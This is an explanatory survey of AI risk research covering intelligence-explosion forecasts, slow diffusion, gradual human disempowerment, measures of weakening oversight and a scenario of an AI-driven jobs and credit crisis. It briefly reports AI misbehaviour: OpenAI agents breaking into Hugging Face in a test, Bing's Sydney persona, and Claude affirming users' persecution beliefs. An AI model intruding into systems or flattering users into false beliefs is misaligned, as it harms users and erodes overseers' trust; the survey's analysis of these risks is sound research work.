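A task that AI can't do may limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI system whose training cost is the sum of the costs of two processes. Suppose each accounts for half the total, and AI research makes one a hundred times cheaper but cannot improve the other. The total cost falls by just under half. Progress would look spectacular for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

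Obstacles outside the laboratories may matter too. According to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### A century of change in ten years

Faster AI research would matter most if it sped up other research too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

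They point out that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI's growth adds little to total research effort as long as AI does little of the work. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort, growing by 4 per cent a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing tenfold each year. Total effort rises by 13 per cent in the first year and 83 per cent in the second. In the third year it rises more than fivefold, because AI now does most of the research.

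To show what this might feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The United States bombs Hiroshima three months after starting its atomic bomb project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. After the real crisis, his brother Robert wrote that if they had had only 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

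An intelligence explosion would speed up events but not people, who would still need to sleep, read, argue and change their minds at the usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its main meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required at least 15 days' public notice.

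AI advisers could help officials understand a problem sooner, and a parliament could shorten its notice periods in advance, but people would still need time to agree with one another. In autumn 2020, for example, British governments again acted too late, despite knowing far more about COVID-19 than in the spring.

The weakest step in the argument is from research effort to technological progress. Ideas have become harder to find in many fields, so a hundred times the effort may produce much less than a hundred times the discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computing moving faster than particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. Chan and colleagues add that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, since someone would still have to run experiments,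 build supply chains and comply with regulations. A decade with a century's progress in software and twenty years' progress in medicine seems more plausible than an equal speed-up in both. Even that uneven progress could overwhelm software regulators.

### Has it started?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the feedback could already keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They estimate from past data that research productivity would have to rise by at least 15 per cent for each additional point on the index for the feedback to keep accelerating.

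They then estimate the actual rise. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. By 2026, technical staff at Anthropic reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold over the same period, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold.

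The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the feedback is less likely to have passed the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average, and the gains have probably been growing. If productivity doubled over the first eleven points and doubled again over the last five, the most recent rate would be 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

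Chan and colleagues also think the threshold has not been reached, but they are more alarmed. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who both signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The group expects AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Anthropic reports that between March and August 2026, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the length of tasks that AI can complete, and suggest that it could handle months-long research projects by mid-2028.

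The 26 per cent is Anthropic's own figure, and the remaining work may be harder to automate. According to the paper itself, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025 it published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its previous model did, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, after AI made faster progress on long tasks, it moved its dates earlier again. Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes this quickly, but no single date deserves much weight when forecasts shift by years within a few months. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence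 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that nobody has systematically tested Tom Davidson's earlier, influential model of takeoff, whose results depend heavily on how quickly AI can replace researchers.

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the data don't show the acceleration. In *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (2026), he argues that the performance of OpenAI's models on the company's own research tasks has been flat. The Epoch index has also kept rising at roughly the same rate since 2024. That steady rate is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that progress has been drastically faster since about the summer, unless the index doesn't measure what has changed.

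Naam's evidence is good reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but it is less informative about the next few years. In the example with *r* = 2, the second doubling takes eight and a half months instead of twelve, a difference that a noisy index could easily hide. OpenAI says that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal programming grew 100-fold in six months. If all that additional AI labour produced no visible acceleration, returns may be diminishing quickly, or the share may have started so small that it remained small even after the increase.

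OpenAI could settle part of this by publishing the share. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any AI company spends on running AI for research. Companies also use their newest systems internally before anyone else can. The first reliable warning of an intelligence explosion would therefore probably appear in a company's private records, and governments would see it only if the company chose to share it or the law required disclosure.

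### How quickly the rest of society would change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that most workplaces might change at their usual pace even if AI improved very quickly. They distinguish between AI models improving, companies building useful products with them, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work.

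Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known comparison is with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and even more slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill. They also think that some abilities can develop only through real-world use, as with driverless cars, which needed years of cautious testing on public roads.

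Business surveys have supported them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers is probably misleading as further support, because the gap between its two forecasts mostly reflects how the questions were worded. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only in 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of this 69-year gap to the time needed for economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

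Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He points out that many doctors, lawyers and programmers began using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. An AI system that could do a whole job might also require less reorganisation than electric motors did, because a firm could instruct it like a remote employee.

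Falling prices would help AI spread. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if AI gained no new abilities. But factory owners still had to redesign their factories when electricity became cheap, and a hospital with a cheap AI system would still have to decide who was responsible for the system's errors.

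The comparison with electricity is least helpful for AI research. The feedback depends on only a few companies adopting AI, and they already have the computers and expertise and gain an advantage over their rivals by moving quickly. Anthropic's rise from 1 to 26 per cent took five months. Hospitals could therefore take decades to change, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, while AI companies change within a year or two. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related possibility, in which AI progress accelerates on narrow tasks such as improving algorithms, but not across the broader range of abilities used in the economy.

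### Harm before wide use

Slow diffusion of AI would give workers and employers time to adjust, but it would offer less protection against an attack. A hospital group that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to test it, train its staff and satisfy its insurers, whereas an attacker may need only one copy to work once. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Defenders usually depend on diffusion more than attackers do. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines, deliver them and inject them one person at a time. In computer security, AI can work at full speed on both sides, so defence has a better chance of keeping up. Even there, an AI system might find and fix a flaw in an hour, but the organisations running the software could take weeks to test and install the fix. The order of discoveries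 also matters. If an AI system that can design a pathogen arrives a year before good safeguards against misuse, the public is exposed for that year even if hardly anyone uses AI at work.

Rapid progress could also turn a small lead into a large one. In the example with *r* = 2, suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. The leader's software is only 16 per cent more efficient than its rival's when the leader reaches month 3, but four times as efficient when it reaches month 38. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent it. A rival might do so because it believes the leader could soon use its systems against others, even if the leader has not yet done so.

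The calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, employees change jobs, companies publish some of their methods, and spies steal others. This diffusion would keep the gap smaller and help preserve a balance between states, but it would also give more people access to the dangerous abilities.

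## Gradual loss of human influence to AI

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. It does not require a sudden takeover, an intelligence explosion or an AI system that seeks power. Companies, officials and consumers could cause it by repeatedly choosing AI because it was cheaper or better. The economy might grow throughout, so for years the process would not look like a collapse, or even a decline. People might still have little time to stop it, because the warnings would be ambiguous and the institutions that had to respond would be weakening. Researchers have not shown that the process has begun, but they have measured very little of it.

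### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need human work, so a government or company that ruins the people it relies on weakens itself. This second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

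In the American economy, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, and payments for human work have made up about 60 per cent of output for over a century. Companies grow and sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because someone needs their work. If AI did that work for less, the money would go to the owners of the AI instead. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Young people might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make employers rely on AI sooner.

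In a mild version of this loss of influence, people stay rich through shares or public payments, but a growing part of the economy serves purposes other than their own. In a severe version, AI operations outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford some necessities.

Culture has depended on people to believe and repeat ideas, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. AI systems could write, recommend and repeat ideas among themselves, so a harmful idea might keep spreading even if it destroyed its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of text can now make unrelated models behave similarly. But people spread those conversations because they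 found them interesting, so Sydney is weak evidence that a culture could continue without people.

States have needed their people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need for an educated workforce encouraged even authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan to invest in schools, and both countries later became democracies. Governments have also needed people to enforce their orders. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because officers avoided attacking the Russian parliament. If AI ran surveillance and controlled the weapons, a government might not need officers who could refuse its orders.

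### A state that no longer lives on wages

In a hypothetical country, the government raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from taxes on wages and workers' purchases and 20 from taxes on companies. Over the next two decades, AI takes over most paid work and the economy grows. Revenue doubles to 200 units, of which 190 come from AI companies and only 10 from wages. The government spends 90 units on a basic income for everyone, and most people live better than before.

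But their bargaining position is much worse. A year-long strike by half the workforce would have cost the government 40 per cent of its revenue at the start, even before counting lost company profits, but would now cost it 2.5 per cent. If a tenth of the population had emigrated at the start, the government would have lost 8 units in tax. Now it would lose 1 unit in tax and save 9 in basic income, so it would gain 8 units by driving them out.

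Elections could continue, and voters could still remove a government that cut the basic income, but only if the losing side left office. A president who ignored an election result used to risk strikes, unpaid taxes and a mutiny. In this country, strikes and unpaid taxes would hardly matter, and AI-run security forces would remove the risk of mutiny.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a country to a rentier state, which lives on oil or other outside income and therefore has less reason to listen to its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so established institutions can survive large oil revenues. Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff their own army, though, while the hypothetical citizens do little of this.

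### How one loss weakens the other defences

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy government would correct a failing economy, or that a healthy culture would correct a failing government, because influence also runs the other way. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. In the hypothetical country, AI companies provide 95 per cent of government revenue, so if they threatened to move abroad, any minister who wanted to regulate them would have to take the threat very seriously.

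A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. The basic income solved an economic problem, but it made citizens dependent on the government while the government was ceasing to depend on them. If officials then regulated AI-made news and entertainment to protect the public from manipulation, they would gain power over what the public heard about them. Giving voters more direct control over the government would help only if the voters had not been manipulated.

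Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, including higher taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps. Each requires giving up something valuable, so companies would have a reason to evade it, and a country that acted alone could fall behind its rivals. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

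### Slow erosion and a sudden end

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. A decisive risk is the risk of a single, abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that gradually make society less able to withstand shocks, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

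Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has damaged public debate, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this has ended civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents at once. Financial markets crash, people riot, and years of growing distrust prevent governments from cooperating. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

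"Gradual" and "overnight" can therefore describe two phases of one process. In the society Kasirzadeh describes, the build-up lasts more than a decade, and the fast phase starts on the day of the blackout.

The scenario is less convincing about how much the gradual weakening of society matters. Kasirzadeh says a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently weakened society, but the scenario's trigger, a simultaneous blackout on three continents, would be a disaster for a healthy one too. A smaller trigger would have tested her hypothesis better. She also answers the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity by arguing that the world is now much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But in richer countries, food supplies, payments and public order mostly held during the pandemic.

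In the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, people could lose their influence over courts, parliaments and companies while these institutions kept operating, even without a blackout. The scenario could still end abruptly, for instance if the government of the hypothetical country cancelled an election and nobody could stop it.

### Why slow may not mean more time

The time available to respond to a crisis begins with the first reliable warning, and a slow loss of human influence to AI may not produce one until late. A crisis lasting thirty years therefore does not necessarily leave more time to respond than one lasting thirty days.

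In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research institute RAND describes three ways people could lose their say in decisions. An organisation can automate people out of a decision, or it can let AI systems take part alongside them. The third way, which is the hardest to notice, is for AI to narrow the options people choose from. If an AI system reduces twenty possible policies to three, a minister still chooses freely among the three but never learns about the other seventeen. The minister signs off on policies as before, so the loss of influence has no particular date.

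Each step may also be sensible. A tax office that lets AI check simple returns probably makes fewer mistakes and frees its staff for difficult cases. The same argument then applies to slightly harder cases, and after enough steps no employee may understand how the office assesses anyone. Boudreaux warns that thousands or millions of such reasonable decisions could leave no human really deciding anything. Yet blocking any single step would usually make the service slower and more expensive.

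The danger is more serious in the armed forces, where the decisions humans lose control of may include whether to fire. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders might detect a subtle loss of control only after they had ceded authority. It suggests that researchers could detect the trend earlier by following the same institutions over time, but they would first need to define clearly what they were looking for.

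People may become less able to respond the longer they wait. In the hypothetical country, a strike in the fifth year would put far more pressure on the government than a strike in the twentieth. Officials also become less able to respond as experienced staff retire and nobody learns to do the work without AI.

### When urgent problems crowd out slow ones

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to explain why governments would let people gradually lose influence to AI. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises before slow, hidden ones. Sahoo argues that AI systems designed to hold people's attention would strengthen this habit by promoting whatever was most dramatic. Agencies would move their best analysts to the latest emergency, leaving fewer experts to work on prevention. The next crisis would then be harder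 to avoid, and officials under pressure would hand more decisions to AI because it was faster.

Something like this was already visible in 2026. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture by an OpenAI employee, describes an urgent effort that autumn to fix security flaws that AI had found in the internet's basic software. The lecturer expected another urgent problem the next month, and thought governments would make much of their AI policy amid such emergencies. Fixing the flaws was obviously right, but a government could deal well with every emergency and never decide what role people should have in an economy run largely by AI.

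Sahoo also puts the argument into an equation. Let *C* be an institution's capacity to challenge and change what AI systems recommend. Each year

*C*(next year) = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*).

*D* is the share of decisions the institution delegates to AI. *U* is 1 if its staff leave their expertise unused and 0 if they keep using it. An institution that delegates half its decisions and leaves its expertise unused loses 13 per cent of its capacity a year. It has half its capacity left after five years and a quarter after ten.

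This would leave less time to begin a response. Suppose a reform takes two years at full capacity and twice as long at half capacity. If the loss becomes irreversible after 15 years, an institution that keeps its full capacity can wait 13 years to begin the reform, but the weakening institution has to begin after about eight and a half years, when the problem is less obvious.

The equation helps show how the delay works, but its numbers deserve little trust. Sahoo's simulation reaches an irreversible loss in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to challenge AI decisions and governments reserve some attention for important issues. These figures follow from the assumed rates of decay. One work cited for those rates is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a title that suggests no support for decay in government agencies' ability to govern. The equation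 also assumes much of the irreversibility that the simulation finds, because it has no term for hiring or retraining, so capacity can only stay level or fall.

Sahoo's main practical proposal does not depend on those figures. Governments could give prevention agencies budgets that officials cannot divert during an emergency. They could also require people to work through some important decisions themselves, even when AI would be faster, so that they keep the skill. Both measures would waste some money in most years.

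A gradual loss of influence gives countries time to try different policies and copy the ones that work, and it gives voters several chances to change course. Mistakes are also easier to reverse than in a fast crisis such as a bank run. But governments can use the extra time only if someone measures the loss early and officials can still act on the result. The western Roman court, for example, failed to retake Carthage despite having decades to do it.

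### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks these scenarios are implausible because the people in them react so little. He argues that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, organised opposition and political conflict. Both treat technology as the main cause of social change and the public mostly as onlookers.

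Jedlička has plenty of historical counterexamples to draw on. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods, and in the 1830s farm workers attacked threshing machines. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier displaced workers did. He also expects an opposing camp of people whose jobs or investments depend on AI, and some people may defend AI companions they have grown attached to. The two camps could come into open conflict.

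He also doubts that the process would be uniform across the world. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government controls companies and public debate more tightly. People in one region could lose much of their influence while people in another kept theirs.

Jedlička himself proposes the idea of a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. The technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold at which AI transforms the world, for instance through an intelligence explosion. He compares such expectations to the fear that starts a bank run. If millions of workers became convinced that AI would make them powerless within five years, they might strike, sabotage data centres or elect a government that banned further development, all before the AI they feared existed.

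The forecast could therefore prevent the outcome it predicted, but governments might instead suppress the opposition and strengthen the existing order for decades. A reaction counts as a social singularity only if it is strong enough to redirect the development or control of AI. Ordinary protest and slow regulation do not count, and the company pauses of 2026 were too brief to have that effect.

It would be hard to predict the date of such a break, because opposition can build up unseen, as some of it did in the Soviet Union. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years or decades before unrest erupted. A government preparing for advanced AI might face a crisis well before the technology was ready.

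Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission of resistance, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolution. Their best reply is that resistance depends on the leverage that AI removes. They argue that these methods work because companies need workers and governments need soldiers and taxpayers. Hollywood writers won limits on AI in 2023, when studios still needed their scripts. The Luddites had less success, since the government could send troops and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

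Timing could also weaken resistance. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. People would then have the least reason to protest when they had the most power to do so. By the time most of them were angry, automation would be nearly complete and a general strike might achieve little. If resistance succeeded in one country, business could also move to countries with fewer restrictions.

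This reply assumes that people act only after they have been hurt, whereas in Jedlička's social singularity they react to what they expect. The disagreement is largely about whether enough people would organise while they still had leverage. Public awareness is growing. In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* explained gradual disempowerment to a general audience and reported that researchers wanted preparations to start now.

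Jedlička's critique makes a smooth, worldwide loss of human influence look unlikely. He doesn't show that resistance would succeed or specify the conditions under which it would. If he is right about the conflict, there might be more points at which the process could stop, but it could also become violent with little warning.

### What would count as evidence

Evidence that people have lost influence doesn't show that the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this distinction with a scale from 0 (no meaningful human influence) to 1 (strong influence), on which a low score describes only one moment. The loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain influence, and this could happen while they still hold all their formal powers.

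Kulveit and colleagues, Boudreaux and Sahoo suggest various trends to watch. Most of these also have innocent explanations:

| Measure | Worrying trend | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national output paid for human work | Falls for years while output grows | More people have retired |
| How often people override an AI recommendation | Falls | The recommendations have improved |
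| Time officials have to make a decision | Gets shorter | The remaining cases are simpler |
| How long experts stay in prevention agencies | Gets shorter | Other employers pay better |
| Complexity of new laws | Rises | The laws deal with more complex subjects |

The override rate alone can mislead, because it can fall either when an AI system makes fewer mistakes or when officials check its work less. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a month, 50 of them are wrong, and officials catch and override 40. A year later they override only 8. If the system now makes only 10 mistakes a month, officials still catch 80 per cent of them and oversight has not weakened. If it still makes 50, they catch only 16 per cent and have largely stopped checking. The agency could find out which has happened by planting some mistakes and counting how many the officials catch.

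People could directly test whether they can take a task back from AI by trying to do it without AI. A tax office, for example, could switch off its AI for a week each year and see whether the staff could still assess returns. If the tests suggested that staff would need a month to take the work back in the first year and six months in the fifth, that would be stronger evidence of declining control than a survey of how much control they felt they had.

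Hardly any of this has been measured yet. Labour's share of American output was still about 60 per cent in the figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, and most executives in the survey mentioned earlier had seen no effect of AI on employment. The clearest sign of rapid delegation is the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with only high-level supervision, but the company's managers may still be able to reverse this change.

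The largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individual users. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that could give a user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead to actions that conflicted with the user's values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worst cases, Claude agreed with users that others were persecuting them, or wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

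In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. New models came out around then, but different users may also have started sending ratings. Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, so a company that trained its models to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse.

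These results provide little evidence about whether people are losing influence over governments and markets. The researchers measured the potential for harm within single conversations, and usually could not see what users did afterwards. Their definition also covers a person's beliefs and choices, but not power. A citizen of the hypothetical country could fully understand her situation, vote according to her own values and still have no effect on what her government did.

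## A jobs and credit crisis caused by AI

AI could also cause a crisis at roughly the speed of a deep recession, over one to three years. Companies would replace office workers faster than those workers could find similar jobs, and those who lost their salaries would stop spending and fall behind on their debts. The best-known version is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), usually called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini, an investment research firm, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". American payroll data up to June 2026 show no sign of widespread job losses from AI, though young people in the most exposed occupations are doing worse than their peers.

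### From layoffs to mortgages

Citrini published the scenario in February 2026 as a memo dated June 2028. By then, US unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its peak of October 2026. The crisis develops in six overlapping steps:

| Step | Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | From early 2026 | Companies replace office staff with AI, and profits rise |
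| Software firms | From mid-2026 | Customers demand discounts or write their own programs |
| Spending | First half of 2027 | Households cut back, and a recession begins |
| Private credit | July to November 2027 | Software firms default on their loans, and markets crash |
| Mortgages | First half of 2028 | House prices fall in cities with many technology jobs |
| Government | June 2028 | Politicians are still arguing about how to help |

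In a normal recession, companies with falling sales cut their investment. Citrini argues that they would keep buying AI because it costs less than the employees it replaces. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

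Share prices of several companies named in the scenario fell within days of its publication. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith doubts that investors learned anything new. He thinks they panicked together and sold the shares that Citrini mentioned.

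### Would the layoffs feed on themselves?

Citrini describes a loop "with no natural brake", in which layoffs reduce spending, lower sales squeeze profits, and companies replace more people with AI. Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, replied that there are several brakes. It noted that the share of Americans using AI at work every day was stable, and that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on a year earlier. It also argued that mass automation would require much more computing power, and that the price of computing would rise until some workers were cheaper than AI. Neither firm is neutral, since Citrini sells research to investors and Citadel Securities makes its money by trading.

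If AI keeps getting cheaper to run as quickly as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a temporary shortage of computing power would delay automation more than prevent it.

Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) makes a more basic objection. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as people at programming and 10 times as good at caring for patients. If AI does a care task that would take a person an hour, it gives up programming that would take a person ten hours. A person who does the same task gives up only one hour of programming. It is therefore more efficient for people to do the caring, even though AI is better at both jobs.

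This is a good reason to expect that people will still have work, but it doesn't guarantee what the work will pay. Economic Forces accepts that some wages may fall, and treats lower wages as how the market makes people competitive again. In Citrini's scenario, a product manager who loses her $180,000 job finds work driving for Uber, but she earns $45,000, which isn't enough to pay a mortgage based on her old salary.

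*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might automate too much even if they all foresaw the damage. Suppose ten competing firms pay each worker $100,000, and AI can do the same job for $30,000. A laid-off worker recovers 30 per cent of her income through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the $70,000 she loses on this industry's products. Each layoff therefore costs the industry $35,000 in sales, but the firm responsible loses only a tenth of that, or $3,500.

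The firm will automate a job if installing the AI costs less than $66,500 (the $70,000 saving minus its own $3,500 loss). But automating the job raises the ten firms' combined profits only if installation costs less than $35,000. If each successive job is harder to automate, the firms will automate almost twice as many jobs as would maximize their combined profits. A firm that automated fewer jobs while its rivals did not would lose money to them.

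The model supports Citrini's claim that individually sensible decisions can do collective damage. It doesn't support an endless spiral, because the firms stop automating at a fixed level, and it doesn't estimate how many months they take to reach that level.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models the spiral over time, as a stress test rather than a forecast. New kinds of work may absorb the people AI displaces, labour's share of income may settle at a lower level, or the spiral may run out of control. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves and spreads compared with how fast new tasks are created. However, the stability formula in the main text seems to contain a sign error, because it makes faster displacement more stable, the opposite of Chen's conclusion. The three possibilities are useful, but the calculated thresholds between them deserve little trust.

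### Where the money goes

Citrini's second link is from lost salaries to lower spending. Citrini assumes that the top fifth of American earners account for roughly 65 per cent of consumer spending, so losing a few well-paid jobs would reduce spending disproportionately. That figure is at the top of Chen's range of 47 to 65 per cent.

Citrini also uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Economic Forces and Citadel both say this is impossible. Every dollar of output is somebody's income, so money that no longer goes to workers must go to the owners of the AI. Owners spend some of it, and their savings can pay for investment such as data centres.

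The objection is correct as accounting, but it doesn't establish how large the total will be. Imas (2026), in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, assumes that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. In Citrini's scenario, labour's share of output falls by ten percentage points between 2024 and 2028. On Imas's assumptions, this would reduce consumer spending by 7 per cent of output, or about $2 trillion a year in the American economy.

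Investment would have to fill most of that gap, and in Citrini's scenario it doesn't. The large technology companies there spend $600 billion to $800 billion a year on data centres, at most $150 billion more than the $650 billion of AI investment that Citadel reports for 2026. Lower prices, other investment or government spending could make up the difference, but a recession is plausible if they do so slowly.

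In Imas's own, much more extreme example, labour's share of income falls from 60 per cent to 5, and output drops by almost half because the owners of capital already have most of what they want. Investment would have to rise from 15 per cent of output to over 50 to keep output level. Imas thinks the economy probably wouldn't shrink in practice, because work would have to disappear quickly while wealthy people ran out of things to buy and governments did nothing.

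### From failing software firms to bad loans

Software companies lose revenue in two ways in the scenario. Customers can threaten to write their own programs with AI, so one customer negotiates a 30 per cent discount. Many software firms also charge for each employee who uses the product, so a customer that cuts 15 per cent of its staff cancels 15 per cent of its licences.

Shearing (2026), chief economist of the consultancy Capital Economics, answers in *On that AI “doom loop”* that a software firm's lost revenue is its customers' saving. He accuses Citrini of treating damage to particular industries as damage to the whole economy. Economic Forces adds that, by Citrini's own count, half the workforce does other kinds of work, in places such as building sites and hospitals, which can't replace their nurses at a mid-year budget review.

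Shearing's argument works better for spending than for debt. If a software firm loses $10 million in sales and its customers save $10 million, their combined income hasn't changed. But the customers don't have to repay the firm's loans, so its lenders still lose money.

Many of those lenders would be private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies and manage about $2.5 trillion worldwide. Citrini notes that large managers say 7 to 13 per cent of their assets are in software. In the scenario, a $5 billion loan to the software company Zendesk falls to 58 cents on the dollar. If 13 per cent of all private credit were in software and every loan there fell that far, the funds would lose about $137 billion, or 5.5 per cent of their assets. That loss would be painful, but it would equal only about half of 1 per cent of annual American output.

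The losses would also come more slowly than in a bank run, because investors in these funds usually can't withdraw their money on demand. Citrini's crash depends on life insurers, which hold much of this debt on behalf of ordinary savers. In its scenario, worried regulators require the insurers to hold more capital, so the insurers have to sell assets in a falling market. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, gives this part of the scenario some independent support. It warns that insurers, asset managers and pension funds hold overlapping investments, so a change in expectations about AI could cause them losses through several investments at once. Smith still considers an AI-driven financial crisis unlikely, and he complains that Citrini never sets out the economic model behind its story.

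Mortgages are the weakest part of the scenario's argument, judging by its own figures. House prices in San Francisco fall 11 per cent in a year, but the borrowers Citrini worries about made down payments of 20 per cent. Someone who bought a $1 million house with an $800,000 loan could sell it for $890,000 and repay the bank. Losses would become widespread only if prices fell further or almost nobody was buying. Citrini concedes that missed payments in June 2028 remain well below their 2008 levels.

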